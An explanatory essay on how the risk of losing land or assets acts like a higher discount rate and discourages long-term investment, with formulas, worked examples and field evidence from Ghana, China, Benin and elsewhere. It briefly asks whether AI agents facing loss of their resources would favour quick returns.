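# Insecure property rights and long-term investment, and what they suggest about AI agents

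## What are insecure property rights, and why would they discourage building?

Property rights are the enforceable ability to use an asset, exclude others from it, take the income it earns and transfer it. They are insecure when the holder runs a real risk of losing the asset, or its income, to someone stronger. Economists have argued since the eighteenth century that people with insecure rights build less, and that they cut back most on things that pay off slowly. Adam Smith applied the argument to tenant farmers in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that a tenant with a lease of several years might sensibly put his own money into improving the farm, since he could expect to recover it with a profit before the lease ran out. But in much of Europe the law let others evict him before then, and a tenant who knew this had reason not to invest. *The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry,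 2008), a study of farming in southern Ghana, quotes the passage as an early statement of the idea it tests.

Later economists mostly set the problem aside. Ghatak (2020), in *Property Rights and Productivity of Resource Allocation in Developing Countries*, points out that the textbook model of a market assumes there is no extortion, so nobody in it worries that an official or a neighbour will seize the harvest. That assumption matters little for a trade that two people complete on the spot, but it matters a good deal when months or years pass between the work and the income.

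### The basic terms

Suppose a farmer is thinking of planting mango trees on one of her fields. She must buy seedlings and spend weeks digging, watering and fencing. The trees will bear nothing for several years, and then they will bear fruit for decades.

The orchard is a long-horizon asset, meaning that it requires money or other resources now and brings returns over years. Mines, factories and improvements to soil are long-horizon assets too, and some of these involve no construction. The Ghanaian farmers whom Goldstein and Udry studied restored their maize and cassava plots by leaving them fallow, or unplanted, so that nutrients could return and weeds die back. Soil scientists working in the area recommend about six to eight years of fallow. Resting a field costs the farmer almost no money, but she gives up the crops she could have grown in those years to get a better harvest afterward.

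The seedlings and weeks of labour are a sunk cost, meaning she cannot recover them if she loses or abandons the project. She could still drive away or sell a tractor. Losing the field therefore hurts her most when she has invested in the land itself.

Tenure security is a landholder's confidence that they will keep their land and what it produces. It can change even when the land does not. Botea, Goldstein and colleagues explain in *Certified to Stay?* (2026), a study of widows in rural Benin, that where women's land rights are informal, a husband's death can sharply limit his widow's access to land and her ability to stay in her home, especially if she has no male heir. She may work the same field with the same skill as before, but have much less reason to plant a tree in it.

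Tenure is insecure when the holder risks expropriation, which here has a broader meaning than usual and covers any loss of an asset or its income to someone stronger, whether a state, a neighbour, a rival or a thief. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, use the term in a similarly broad sense that includes outright seizure by a government, unexpected export taxes, theft by private parties and the actions of capricious or ineffective courts. These all have the same effect on an investor, who loses earnings she was counting on. Philip IV of France began seizing the assets of the Knights Templar in 1307 to relieve his finances, and Henry VIII took over the land of the English monasteries between 1536 and 1541 (by some estimates, more than 30% of the land holdings in England). Most expropriation is on a smaller scale, such as when a neighbour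 moves a boundary a little each season or a brother-in-law makes a rival claim.

A person can also hold some property rights over an asset but not others. Besley and Ghatak (2010), in *Property Rights and Economic Development*, distinguish the right to use an asset from the right to transfer it by sale, gift or bequest, and from the right to make contracts over it, such as renting it out or pledging it for a loan. A villager who fishes in a common lake may use it but may not keep other villagers out. The same right can also be secure at one time and insecure at another. In the Ghanaian villages, people virtually never lost a plot while crops were standing on it. They risked losing it during the fallow years, when it looked idle and the leaders of the extended family, who allocate its land, could assign it to someone else. So a farmer there could plant cassava with confidence and still hesitate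 to leave the land fallow to restore the soil.

### Why loss risk acts like impatience

People generally prefer money now to the same money later. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a holder marks down future payoffs. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment of 105 next year is worth 100 today. The present value of a project is what its future payoffs are worth today, after discounting and allowing for the chance that the holder will lose the project.

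That chance per period is the loss risk, which economists also call the hazard rate. Write r for the discount rate (for an investor who can borrow and lend freely, this is the interest rate) and p for the yearly loss risk. A payoff due next year shrinks twice. The holder divides it by 1 + r because she must wait, and multiplies it by 1 − p because she may no longer hold the asset when the payoff arrives. Each unit of next year's payoff is therefore worth

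(1 − p) / (1 + r)

today. For a payoff n years away she applies the factor n times. Bohn and Deacon build their whole model of investment on this expression, and they gloss it by saying that ownership risk "is analogous to a higher discount rate".

For example, a holder who discounts at 5% can afford only one of two projects. Project A costs 100 and pays 130 after one year. Project B costs 100 and pays 300 after ten years. The table gives each project's present value minus its cost.

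| Yearly loss risk | Net gain from A (pays in 1 year) | Net gain from B (pays in 10 years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.8 | 84.2 |
| 2% | 21.3 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 11.4 | −35.8 |

With no risk, B is better by a wide margin. A overtakes it at a loss risk of about 4.3% a year. B stops being worthwhile at about 5.9%, and A at roughly 19%. Between about 6% and 19%, the holder still invests, but only in the quicker project, A. An observer who recorded only whether she invested would miss that she had given up the slower one.

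This happens because the risk compounds. Project A faces the 10% risk once, so it keeps 90% of its expected value. Project B faces it ten times, so the chance that the holder still has the project when it pays off is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A one-off 10% tax on the payoffs would have taken the same share from both projects and left B well ahead.

The holder discounts the future at 5% in every row of the table, but at a loss risk of 10% she makes the same choices as a perfectly secure person with a discount rate of 16.7% (1.05 divided by 0.9, minus 1). Someone who saw only their choices could not tell the two apart, and might conclude that the insecure holder was short-sighted. If the risk went away, she would go back to project B, but the impatient person would not. This is why Goldstein and Udry estimated the yearly chance of losing a fallow plot directly, and only then worked out what discount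 rates would explain the farmers' choices.

Many assets pay a little every year instead of one lump at the end. For these the continuous-time version of the rule is handier. If an asset yields a steady income of y a year for ever, and the holder faces a constant loss risk h, the present value is

y / (r + h).

After t years the holder still has the asset with probability e^(−ht), and discounting multiplies the value of that year's income by e^(−rt). The product is e^(−(r+h)t), so the risk of loss adds to the discount rate. (For small numbers, h and the yearly probability p are nearly the same.) Suppose a drainage ditch costs 100 and adds 10 to every future harvest. At r = 5%, it is worth 200 to a farmer who is sure to keep her land. If h is 5%, it is worth 100, which just covers the cost. If h is 10%, it is worth about 67, so she does not dig it.

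The same factor also governs how long to wait, in cases where the holder chooses the length of the investment. Fallowing is one. Let π(τ) be the profit from a plot after τ years of rest, a quantity that rises with τ but by less each year, and let d stand for (1 − p)/(1 + r). If the farmer repeats the cycle indefinitely and cropping takes no time, harvests arrive after τ, 2τ, 3τ years and so on, and the plot is worth π(τ) × d^τ / (1 − d^τ). Its value is highest when

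π′(τ) / π(τ) = −ln d / (1 − d^τ).

The left side is the proportional gain in profit from one more year of rest, and the right side is the cost of delaying this harvest and all later ones by a year. A higher risk of losing the plot raises the cost of delay, so the farmer shortens the rest. Goldstein and Udry note that this is the problem of when to fell a stand of trees, which Faustmann solved in 1849. Cropping actually takes about two years, during which the plot is safe, but they show that allowing for this complicates the algebra without changing the conclusion.

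For simplicity, the formula assumes that the holder loses everything or nothing, gets no compensation, faces the same risk each year, and cares only about the average outcome. A poor farmer who could not survive losing her 100 would be more cautious than the table implies. The formula also assumes that the risk doesn't depend on what the holder does with the asset, which may be the most doubtful assumption. Insecurity can make people build more when building strengthens their claim, and it can slow extraction that needs costly equipment, as with oil.

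### Three routes from security to investment

The formula covers one reason why secure owners might invest more. *Property Rights and Investment Incentives* (Besley, 1995) gives three, which later writers have mostly kept: the owner can expect to keep the returns, can borrow against the asset, and can sell it.

Smith's point about keeping the fruits of one's work applies even to work that pays off within a season, as Besley and Ghatak show with a small model. A farmer chooses how much effort e to put in. She gets a harvest worth A with probability √e and nothing otherwise, and someone takes the harvest from her with probability q. She does best by maximizing the harvest she expects to keep minus her effort, which gives e = ((1 − q)A/2)². If q rises from zero to one half, her effort falls to a quarter of what it was and the expected harvest falls by half. This result depends on her committing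 her effort before she knows whether anyone will take the crop, and on her having some slack in how much she works. If she is already working every hour she has and would gladly work more, a small rise in the risk affects who gets the harvest but not its size.

Insecurity can also divert effort into what Besley and Ghatak call "guard labor", work that lowers the chance of loss and produces nothing else, such as staying at home to watch the house or keeping a field visibly busy. In their model, guarding increases with risk at first, but beyond some point it can fall, because a farmer who expects to lose most of her crop grows less of it and has less to protect. When hours are scarce, however, every rise in risk shifts time from production to guarding.

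Someone with a good project may need to borrow the 100 it costs. If she has a clear right to her land, she can offer it as collateral, which is property that the lender may take if she fails to repay. Her land must then be secure against everyone except the bank, which is hard to arrange. Where credit markets work badly, Ghatak sees only weak evidence that secure rights encourage investment by making borrowing easier, and he gives some practical reasons. Political pressure and slow courts make it difficult for banks to take over land after a default, and in rural areas they rarely do. Lenders may also care about things other than land. In Peru, formal lenders wanted two years in a formal job and a high wage, so a farmer with a perfect title would still not qualify.

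The right to sell matters most for slow projects. The holder of project B might fall ill in the fifth year and need money. If she can sell the half-finished project to a buyer who discounts at 5% and expects to keep it, she should get about 235. If custom or law forbids the sale, she gets nothing back on her 100 for another five years. An owner who can sell can therefore start projects that will last longer than she needs them, or longer than she lives. Sales also move assets to people who can do more with them, which makes improvements worth more.

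A reform may encourage investment through only one of these routes. A land certificate that protects a farmer from eviction but does not let her sell or mortgage the field can encourage her to invest only by making her surer of keeping the returns.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Secure owners often invest more, but it is hard to show that security is the reason. Comparisons between countries are the least helpful evidence. Besley and Ghatak plot a commercial rating of protection against expropriation against income per head in 2000 for many countries. The better-protected countries are richer, but Besley and Ghatak warn that the plot doesn't show which causes which. Good government could produce both safe property and a climate that favours investment. Some researchers try to solve this problem by finding a third factor that affects income only through security. In a well-known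 2001 study, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used death rates among colonial settlers, arguing that where Europeans could survive, they set up institutions that protected property. Other economists replied that education might explain the pattern as well as property rights do. Because there are so few candidates for a third factor, the argument is difficult to settle by comparing whole countries.

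Villages allow many more comparisons, but with the same problem on a smaller scale. About 18% of the people in Goldstein and Udry's sample held some local office, such as lineage head or chief's spokesman, and they were far more confident than others of their rights to land. They were also richer, older, better educated and much more often men. If office holders look after their soil better, the reason may be their secure rights or their greater wealth.

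Investment can also make land rights more secure. In parts of West Africa, farmers mark the edges of their land with trees, and some communities treat planting a tree as close to proof of ownership. Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa*, add that people with only secondary rights to a field, such as those who borrow it, are usually discouraged from planting there. So a farmer with a mango orchard may have secure rights because she planted it. In *Land Tenure Security and Investment Incentives*, Platteau, Brasselle and Gaspart concluded that the supposed effect of security on investment among farms in Burkina Faso disappeared once they accounted for the effect of investment on security.

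These biases can run in opposite directions, so they are harder to correct by guesswork. Households may seek certificates for their best plots, and documented land will then look better tended partly because those plots were better to begin with. But households that fear encroachment may rush to plant along their boundaries. The most threatened land would then show the most investment, which could hide a real deterrent effect.

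One approach is to compare plots within a single household. In southern Ghana husbands and wives farm separate plots and keep separate accounts, and a farmer has four plots on average, some from the extended family and some from rental or sharecropping deals. Comparing a wife's field with her husband's removes whatever the couple share, such as the household's access to credit. Comparing two fields farmed by the same person also removes differences in skill, savings, patience and political standing. The fields themselves can still differ, so Goldstein and Udry tested soil samples and compared plots within 250 metres of each other, reasoning that land changes gradually across the landscape. Besley had earlier compared fields over which the same Ghanaian household held different rights, and found more investment where the rights were stronger.

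Fenske (2011), in *Land tenure and investment incentives*, brought together the West African studies and found that those comparing fields within households are less likely to report a statistically significant link between secure rights and investment. The same is true of studies with small samples and those that record investment only as a yes or a no. Family wealth and connections may produce part of the link in the other studies. Or comparisons within a household may be too limited to detect much, since a family whose four fields are all equally secure contributes no information. The pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right.

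Randomized trials attack the problem from the other end. Instead of searching for people who happen to be more secure, researchers make some people more secure by lot. Goldstein and colleagues studied a programme in rural Benin in which communities mapped their fields, settled disputes over them in front of the neighbours and set cornerstones at the boundaries. Chance determined which villages took part. The rich, the well connected and the keen tree planters should therefore be about as common in the villages that took part as in the others, and a later gap in investment can be put down to the programme. (There was one: households in the chosen villages turned towards tree crops.)

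Randomization does not show which of Besley's routes produced the effect. The cornerstones made encroachment easier to prove, but they could also make a field easier to sell or rent out, and the farmers expected legal certificates to follow at some point. A trial of this kind also does not measure the loss risk in the formula. It compares people who had the programme with people who did not, and researchers must estimate the change in their risk of losing land separately, usually by asking them.

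The formula doesn't depend on who the holder is, so it can be applied to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting on software, money or other resources. Would an agent that could lose its accounts, computing time or data to a rival or a human also choose project A over project B, and spend and extract where a secure agent would build?

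## Do farmers invest less in land they may lose?

Farmland is a good place to test the formula because one family often works several fields and may be surer of keeping some than others. In much of Ghana and China, an extended family or a village has the final say over the land, so farmers' risk of losing it varies a good deal from field to field.

Besley compared fields in two regions of Ghana, focusing on farmers' rights to transfer them. Tree planting was among the investments that increased with those rights. A farmer who can sell or bequeath a field may plant trees on it because she expects to keep the land or because she can pass the trees on, and it is hard to tell which. Besley suggested tests to separate these motives. He also investigated whether farmers were improving their land to strengthen their rights to it.

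Besley's results are therefore better evidence about the right to transfer land than about the fear of losing it. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, a study of rural China, even considered expropriation not to be an important problem in rural Ghana. Goldstein and Udry's work in Akwapim, in southern Ghana, suggests that the seriousness of the problem depends on whether anything is growing in the field.

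### Fields that a farmer may not get back

Goldstein and Udry followed about 240 married couples in four clusters of villages. They interviewed each husband and wife in private 15 times over two years and mapped the plots with GPS. No farmer in the sample used chemical fertilizer on maize and cassava, though some used it on pineapples. The median plot had lain fallow for four years, short of the recommended six to eight.

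They first noticed that wives earned about 900,000 cedis (roughly $400 at the time) less profit per hectare than their husbands on similar plots in the same year. Average profit was only about 600,000 cedis, and many plots ran at a loss, because profit was calculated after subtracting a wage for family labour. Differences in the soil did not explain the gap, which persisted between plots within 250 metres of each other. But husbands had rested their plots for longer, and the gap disappeared among plots with the same length of rest. Each extra year of rest was associated with about 550,000 cedis more profit per hectare.

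Wives rest their land less than their husbands do, even though resting it pays well. Goldstein and Udry attribute this to wives being less sure of getting the land back. They tested the explanation on local office holders, who should be the surest of getting theirs back. Office holders rested their plots for almost two years longer than other members of their own households.

But office holders differ from their neighbours in many other ways, so the more convincing evidence comes from comparing plots by how farmers got them. About 60% of plots belonged to the farmer's own matrilineage, an extended family that traces descent through the mother. Farmers got the rest mainly through rental or sharecropping deals, or from a spouse or father. A lineage elder has influence over lineage land but little over other land. Office holders left lineage plots fallow for more than three years longer than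 other people did, but there was no clear difference on other land. Office holders also left their lineage plots fallow for over two years longer than their own remaining plots, a gap that differences between people cannot explain.

Goldstein and Udry also tested whether wealth explained why officeholders rested their land longer. An extra million cedis, more than the average person in the sample owned, shortened the rest by about a month, an effect they could not distinguish from zero. People who had inherited their offices also rested their land longer, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because villages give office to good farmers.

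Goldstein and Udry estimated the risk of losing a fallow plot from how long each farmer had held each plot, reasoning that people keep secure plots for longer. They allowed for the cropping years, when the plot is safe. Even a male office holder on his own lineage's land faced about a 20% chance of losing a plot in each year that it lay fallow. For a woman without office on land from outside her lineage, the chance was over 40%. Over four fallow years, the man would have about a 41% chance of keeping the plot, and the woman about 13%.

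These risk estimates are probably the least reliable numbers in the study. The calculation accounted for sex, office and the origin of the land, but not for age. Office holders were about twelve years older than other farmers on average, and older people have had more time to hold a field for long. The calculation also treated every short holding as a sign of insecurity, even if the previous user gave up the land willingly. The differences in resting time do not depend on this calculation, so they would stand even if the true risks were much lower.

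In Goldstein and Udry's 2005 draft, seven discussion groups of villagers mostly agreed that uncertainty over land caused short fallows, but several participants said that resting a field could itself lead to losing it. The lineage is supposed to give land to members who need it, and a woman who leaves a field idle appears not to need it. One participant feared that her husband's benefactors "will think we don't need it and take it". The risk of loss then depends partly on what the holder does, which the simple formula does not allow for.

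Goldstein and Udry built a model around this idea. Lineage leaders want to help the poor but cannot see what people earn from trading, which many villagers do alongside farming. People with a good income from trade won't bother to cultivate depleted soil, but poor people will, so leaders can use constant cultivation as a test of need. Two patterns in the data fit the model. People who talked with an office holder at least twice a week rested their land about as long as office holders did, perhaps because the leaders already knew their circumstances. The gap between office holders and others was also wider in lineages that were short of land. Short fallows may therefore be a drawback of a system that gives poor villagers land to farm. Goldstein and Udry note that West Africa has almost no rural landless class.

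### Inputs that last and inputs that don't

One farmer's plots may still differ in ways that nobody measured. Another approach is to compare two inputs a farmer puts into the same soil, one that lasts for years and one that is gone by the end of the season.

If farmers in insecure villages use less manure, the reason may be fear of losing the land, but it may also be poor soil, little skill or a heavy tax on the harvest. Most of these other causes would also discourage the use of chemical fertilizer, probably by a similar amount. The risk of losing the land next year should instead reduce spending on inputs that pay off in later years, such as manure, and have little direct effect on spending that pays off this autumn, such as fertilizer. So if manure use falls and fertilizer use does not, most of the other explanations fail.

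Jacoby and colleagues put this into a model. Organic matter in the soil wears away at a rate δ, and organic fertilizer replaces it. Using r for the discount rate and h for the loss risk, as before, the farmer adds organic fertilizer until

extra yearly output from one more unit of organic matter = cost of that unit × (r + h + δ).

Chemical fertilizer lasts one season, so the rule is that the extra output equals the cost, regardless of the risk of losing the land. That risk can still affect chemical fertilizer use indirectly, if farmers substitute between it and longer-lasting fertilizer or get more from using both together.

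Under this rule, the risk of losing land matters more the longer an investment lasts. Organic fertilizer in this part of China works for four or five years. If 90% of the benefit has gone after four years, δ is about 0.58. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss risk of 11% a year then raises the farmer's required return from 0.68 to 0.79, or about 16%. For an improvement that never wears out, the same risk would raise it from 0.10 to 0.21, more than doubling it. Organic fertilizer is therefore quite a demanding test of whether the risk reduces investment, since it does not last long enough for the risk to matter very much.

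Impatience is still a possible explanation after this comparison, because r and h are added together here, as in the earlier formula. To rule it out, researchers also need to compare plots that the same household holds with different degrees of security.

Researchers could make both comparisons in China in the 1990s. Villages had divided their collective farmland among households in the early 1980s but still owned it, and village leaders periodically took plots back and reassigned them. They did so to keep holdings roughly equal as families grew and shrank, to distribute land more efficiently, and sometimes to reward or punish households over grain quotas and taxes. Farmers could not sell the land, and banks could not lawfully take it as collateral. Security could therefore affect investment through only one of Besley's three routes, the farmer's expectation of keeping the returns.

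Jacoby and colleagues used a 1995 survey of 727 farm households in 31 villages in Hebei and Liaoning, two northern provinces. Some households also had a small private plot, which village leaders nearly always left alone. The researchers found 108 households with detailed records for one private plot and one collective plot, and compared the fertilizer on each. (A mu is one-fifteenth of a hectare.)

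| Input | How long it works | Private plots, average per mu | Collective plots, average per mu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Organic fertilizer | Four to five years | 4.6 cubic metres | 3.5 cubic metres |
| Nitrogen | One season | 16.3 kg | 16.0 kg |
| Phosphate | One season | 2.0 kg | 1.8 kg |

The same families put about a third more organic fertilizer on the plots they were surer of keeping than on their other plots, but nearly the same amount of chemical fertilizer on both. The organic fertilizer was a mixture of manure, dredged soil and rotted plants. Farmers collected it, hauled it and dug it in by hand, which took up about 8% of the average household's working days on crops. They were apparently more willing to do this work on land they expected to keep.

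Private plots had other advantages, such as fewer restrictions on renting them out, so Jacoby and colleagues then looked only at 961 collective plots with different risks of reallocation. They estimated the risks from how long farmers had held their land. If the risk were the same every year, the estimate would be one divided by the average holding time, so a village with an average of five years would have a risk of 20% a year. The actual calculation let the risk change with time since the last reallocation, and accounted for the fact that nobody could have held a plot for longer than the system had existed. They used this predicted risk instead of each farmer's own holding time because one farmer may have kept a plot for ten years through luck.

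The median plot had about an 11% chance of being lost in the coming year, and about a fifth of all plots were almost certain to change hands within ten years. Jacoby and colleagues found that farmers used roughly 4% less organic fertilizer where the risk was 10% higher, but found no clear effect on nitrogen or phosphate use. The few farmers whose contracts ran until at least 2000 used more organic fertilizer and seemed to respond less to the general risk in their village.

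The main weakness is that about 95% of the variation in predicted risk was between villages. With only 31 villages, some other local condition that discourages organic fertilizer might happen to coincide with frequent reallocation. That condition would have to affect organic fertilizer but not chemical fertilizer. Wealth is one possibility, because richer households may buy more chemical fertilizer and spend less time on manure, and richer villages did reallocate land more often. But the estimate changed little when Jacoby and colleagues accounted for household spending, or for farm animals and machinery, family labour and the natural productivity of the village.

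Some activities with a possible later benefit did not vary with the risk of losing land. Farmers in risky villages spent as much time levelling fields and clearing ditches as those in safer ones, and rotated their crops about as often. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that much of the field maintenance has to be repeated every year and so is hardly an investment, and that farmers found organic fertilizer a cheaper way than rotation to rebuild the soil. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

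### Later studies

Later work has not settled the question, and results vary even within Ghana. *Property rights and investment in agriculture*, a study of 560 plots in six villages in Ghana's Brong-Ahafo region, found that differences in tenure significantly influenced farmers' decisions to improve and conserve their land. Kimura (2021), in *Shackles of Kinship Bonds*, lists several African studies that found the same and a larger number that found no significant effect.

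Kimura's own study concerns rubber in western Ghana. A rubber tree needs a large outlay at the start and years of care before it yields anything, so insecurity should discourage planting rubber more than it discourages manuring or leaving land fallow for a few years. He collected data on 541 plots from 228 households that had signed up to grow rubber for a large company. Farmers were less inclined to plant on land they had inherited or received from their lineage, where relatives could reopen the question of who should use it. When they did plant there, they used fewer inputs and got lower yields.

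But Kimura found that formal title to the land was only weakly related to planting rubber, and not related to the plot's later yields. Yields did rise where the rubber company had stepped in to settle the claims of the grower's relatives. A title may do little if the people most likely to challenge it are family members who don't accept it as final.

Kimura is also unsure that fear of losing the land is the main reason for the low investment. Relatives might expect a share of the income even if they never took the field, which would also deter growers. He thinks the most likely explanation is that lenders refuse to finance the first planting on land with several claimants, but he could not tell from his data which explanation was right. His sample also includes only households that had already joined the rubber scheme, so it provides little evidence about families whom insecurity had kept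 from joining.

In *Reallocating wealth*, Leight (2013) reported a much larger response in China than Jacoby and colleagues had. She used each village's past reallocations to predict how insecure its farmers' land was, and estimated that a higher chance of losing a plot cut both inputs and output by around one standard deviation (a measure of how much farms typically differ from one another). This approach is sound only if past reallocations affect today's farming only through insecurity. That is a strong assumption, since a village that often reallocates land may have meddlesome leaders, unusual population growth or other features that affect farming.

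### How much output is lost

Farmers may respond strongly to insecurity without losing much output, and here the evidence from Ghana and China looks very different.

Goldstein and Udry estimated that if each household in Akwapim rested all its plots for its current average time, average household farm profits would rise by about 60,000 cedis, from 240,000, though the typical household would gain nothing. If every plot rested for five years, the average for office holders on lineage land, the average gain would be about 195,000 cedis. They regard the first figure as too low, because it ignores differences in security between households, and the second as probably too high. The margin of error is also wide, because they could not estimate precisely how quickly the benefits of resting diminish. In the 2005 draft, they extended a similar calculation to all Ghanaian land with comparable crops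 and customs and put the loss at 1.4% to 2.1% of national income, but they called this speculative.

Jacoby and colleagues estimated that a guarantee of tenure for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of the median plot in their survey by between 0.3% and 0.9%, depending on the assumptions. Their model gives the reason. If the loss risk is constant, the proportional fall in the land's value for a small proportional rise in risk is the product of three numbers:

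(r + h) / (r + h + δ) × organic fertilizer's share of net output × the responsiveness of organic fertilizer to risk.

With r and h both at 10% and δ at 0.58, the first number is about 0.26. Organic fertilizer contributed only about 6% of the maize yield, and its use fell by about 0.37% for each 1% rise in the loss risk. Multiplying these three numbers gives a fall of about 0.06% in the value of the land for a 10% rise in that risk. Even if organic fertilizer contributed twice as much, the gain from a guarantee would still be under 2%.

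The calculation also counts the land's value to the whole village. When leaders take a plot from one family they give it to another, so the village loses only what the first family would have added to the soil. But the farmer who gives it up loses the plot itself, and she decides how much manure to spread based on her own loss.

Part of the contrast between the two countries therefore comes from differences in farming. Farmers in Akwapim kept land fertile mainly by resting it, and the risk of losing land affected that practice. In the Chinese villages, the risk affected an input that mattered less. Canals, drainage and terraces were mostly the village's responsibility, and much of this work dated from before the 1980s. Jacoby and colleagues warn that they did not examine whether village leaders make these larger investments well. They also left out conversion to orchards and fishponds, which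 insecure farmers might well avoid, reasoning that it would involve only a small part of China's farmland. If Leight is right about the size of the response, however, the losses in China were much greater than Jacoby and colleagues thought.

The evidence is fairly strong that the risk of losing land can, by itself, discourage farmers from looking after it for the long term. In Akwapim, the same farmer rests secure plots for longer than insecure ones, and in northern China, the same family puts more manure on land it expects to keep. It is hard to find another single explanation for both. The size of the effect depends on the crop, the kind of investment and who else might pay for it, so an estimate from one district is a poor guide to other districts.

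These comparisons also cannot show what full security would achieve. They contrast less secure plots with more secure ones nearby, so they don't measure any discouragement that affects everyone in the area equally. In Akwapim, even the best-placed farmers seem to have faced a 20% chance of losing a resting plot each year, so the survey included no fully secure farmers.

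## What changed when land rights were made more secure?

The studies of Ghana and China compared fields that already differed in security. Reforms that raise security offer a more direct test, because researchers can see whether farmers change what they do when the risk of losing their land falls. But governments rarely pick places for reform at random. They may begin where local officials are competent or where land is becoming valuable, and farmers there might have invested more anyway.

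### A lottery among villages in Benin

Benin avoided this problem by using lotteries to choose which villages took part. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a United States aid agency, financed the country's Rural Land Use Plan, which aimed to cover 300 villages. Some 1,235 villages applied, and 576 met the criteria, which included poverty and the frequency of land conflicts. Each of the 40 participating districts then held public lotteries among its eligible villages.

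In the spring of 2011 Goldstein and colleagues surveyed households in 191 of the winning villages and 98 of the losing ones, and collected data on 6,094 parcels. In the average winning village, surveyors had finished setting the cornerstones about 11 months earlier. Farmers were still waiting for their land certificates, so the survey reflects the combined effect of having land mapped and marked and expecting a certificate.

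| Outcome | Share of parcels in losing villages | Difference in winning villages (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cornerstones on the boundary | 6% | +25 |
| Trees planted in the past year | 4.0% | +1.7 |
| Perennial cash crops | 6.7% | +2.6 |
| Annual cash crops | 3.7% | +0.1 (no clear effect) |
| Fertilizer or improved seed | 27.2% | +1.8 (no clear effect) |
| Holder fears losing the land during fallow | 11.6% | +0.7 (no clear effect) |
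| Rented out | 6.5% | −1.6 |

*Formalization without certification?* (Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, reports a 23% to 43% shift toward long-term investment. The figures in the table come from the 2015 working paper, which reported 39% for perennial crops and 43% for tree planting. All of these are proportional increases from a low base. In a year, farmers planted trees on about four in 100 parcels in the losing villages and between five and six in 100 in the winning ones.

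The comparison includes every parcel in the winning villages, although households reported cornerstones on only about a third of them. If the programme encouraged planting only where there were cornerstones, its effect on a marked parcel would be about four times as large. That is probably an overestimate, because some households whose boundaries had both trees and cornerstones may have mentioned only the trees, and settling disputes across the village could reassure farmers whose own fields had no stones.

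Goldstein and colleagues tested about two dozen outcomes, so one or two should look significant by chance. But the two clearest effects on farming were on the outcomes the theory predicts. The perennial crops were cashew, oil palm, teak and acacia, which take years to produce a return. The study found no effect on annual cash crops, fertilizer or improved seed, whose returns come within a season. Jacoby and colleagues had found the same pattern in northern China, where land security affected the use of manure but not chemical fertilizer.

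A small model in the working paper explains the split. A household has a fixed amount of labour to divide between a crop that ripens soon and one that ripens late. Let k₁ and k₂ be the chances of still holding the field when the quick crop and the slow crop are ready, G₁ and G₂ the extra harvest from one more day's work on each, and m the price of the slow crop relative to the quick one. The household does best when

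k₁ × G₁ = m × k₂ × G₂.

More secure rights raise the chance of keeping the field until harvest for both crops, but they raise it more for the slow crop (k₂). Suppose the yearly risk of losing the field falls from 10% to 5%. The chance of keeping it for one year rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of keeping it for five years rises from 59% to 77%. The expected return rises by about 6% for the quick crop and 31% for the slow crop, so the household moves labour into the slow one. Its total labour is fixed, so it changes what it grows without working more. This fits the survey, in which the area cultivated and the labour per hectare stayed about the same.

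The evidence is weakest on whether farmers felt safer. Their stated fear of losing land did not fall, and land conflicts did not clearly become rarer. The only sign of greater security was that the share of parcels household heads said they could sell rose four percentage points, from 55%, and this passed only a loose statistical test. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the missing effect on fear to the difficulty of measuring fear in a survey. They may be right, but it is also possible that some farmers planted trees to strengthen their claims before the certificates arrived, since a planted tree can help to prove ownership. The survey can't rule this out.

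Total output and yields had not risen. Cashew and oil palm take at least four or five years to bear fruit, and the survey took place less than two years after the work began, so it was too early to tell whether the trees would be profitable.

### Women's fields inside and outside the village

According to a World Bank (2016) summary of the trial, women in rural Benin usually hold land through a husband or male relative. The programme reached women less well than men. Female heads of household were 14 percentage points less likely than male heads to have heard of it, and the share of parcels with cornerstones rose by 20 points for women and 28 points for men.

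Even so, women who headed households rested more of their land. The share of their parcels newly left fallow in the past year rose by 1.5 percentage points from almost nothing, closing the gap with men. In Akwapim, Goldstein and Udry had traced women's shorter fallows to weaker claims to land, and the Benin result suggests that stronger claims can lengthen them. But the rise amounts to only about nine parcels, since households headed by women held 907 parcels in the sample, perhaps 600 of them in winning villages.

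Surprisingly, households headed by women in the winning villages harvested about 35% less per hectare on their land inside the village than similar households in the losing villages. They also hired 37 fewer days of labour per hectare there. Meanwhile, they became much more likely to use fertilizer or improved seed on their fields outside the village, which the surveyors had not marked.

Goldstein and colleagues think the women were guarding the land that was still at risk. In a second version of their model, a farmer's presence on a field lowers the chance of losing it. If a day's work protects a weakly held field more than a strongly held one, securing one field can draw labour away to another that is still insecure. Labour could move either way in the model, because a safer field is also a better place to work. The evidence is thin. Only about one parcel in eight lay outside the village,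 probably little more than a hundred for these households, and the rise in hired labour on them was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero. If the explanation is right, a reform that protects only some of a family's fields can reduce output on the protected fields, at least for a time.

### Registers, fences and city titles

Rwanda's pilot land registration programme did not use a lottery, so Ali, Deininger and Goldstein (2014) compared households inside the pilot areas with households just across the administrative boundary, which should have similar soil, weather and markets. According to a summary by Goldstein and colleagues, registration raised the share investing in soil conservation by about 10 percentage points among male-headed households and 19 points among female-headed ones. It had no effect on borrowing or on the land market.

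These effects are much bigger than those in Benin, but the study design is weaker. Officials chose the pilot areas, perhaps for reasons connected with farming, and may have given them other help at the same time. The pilot could also have changed behaviour just across the boundary, for instance if farmers there expected to be included later. In that case the comparison would understate the effect.

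Studies of Ethiopia's land certificates disagree about whether farmers conserved more soil after getting them. One found that a year after getting certificates, farmers were less afraid of losing their land and had done more to conserve soil and water. Another found that productivity had risen by 45% up to eight years later, with no increase in soil conservation. Both relied on simple comparisons of plots over time, so the gains they found may reflect better plots being more likely to get certificates.

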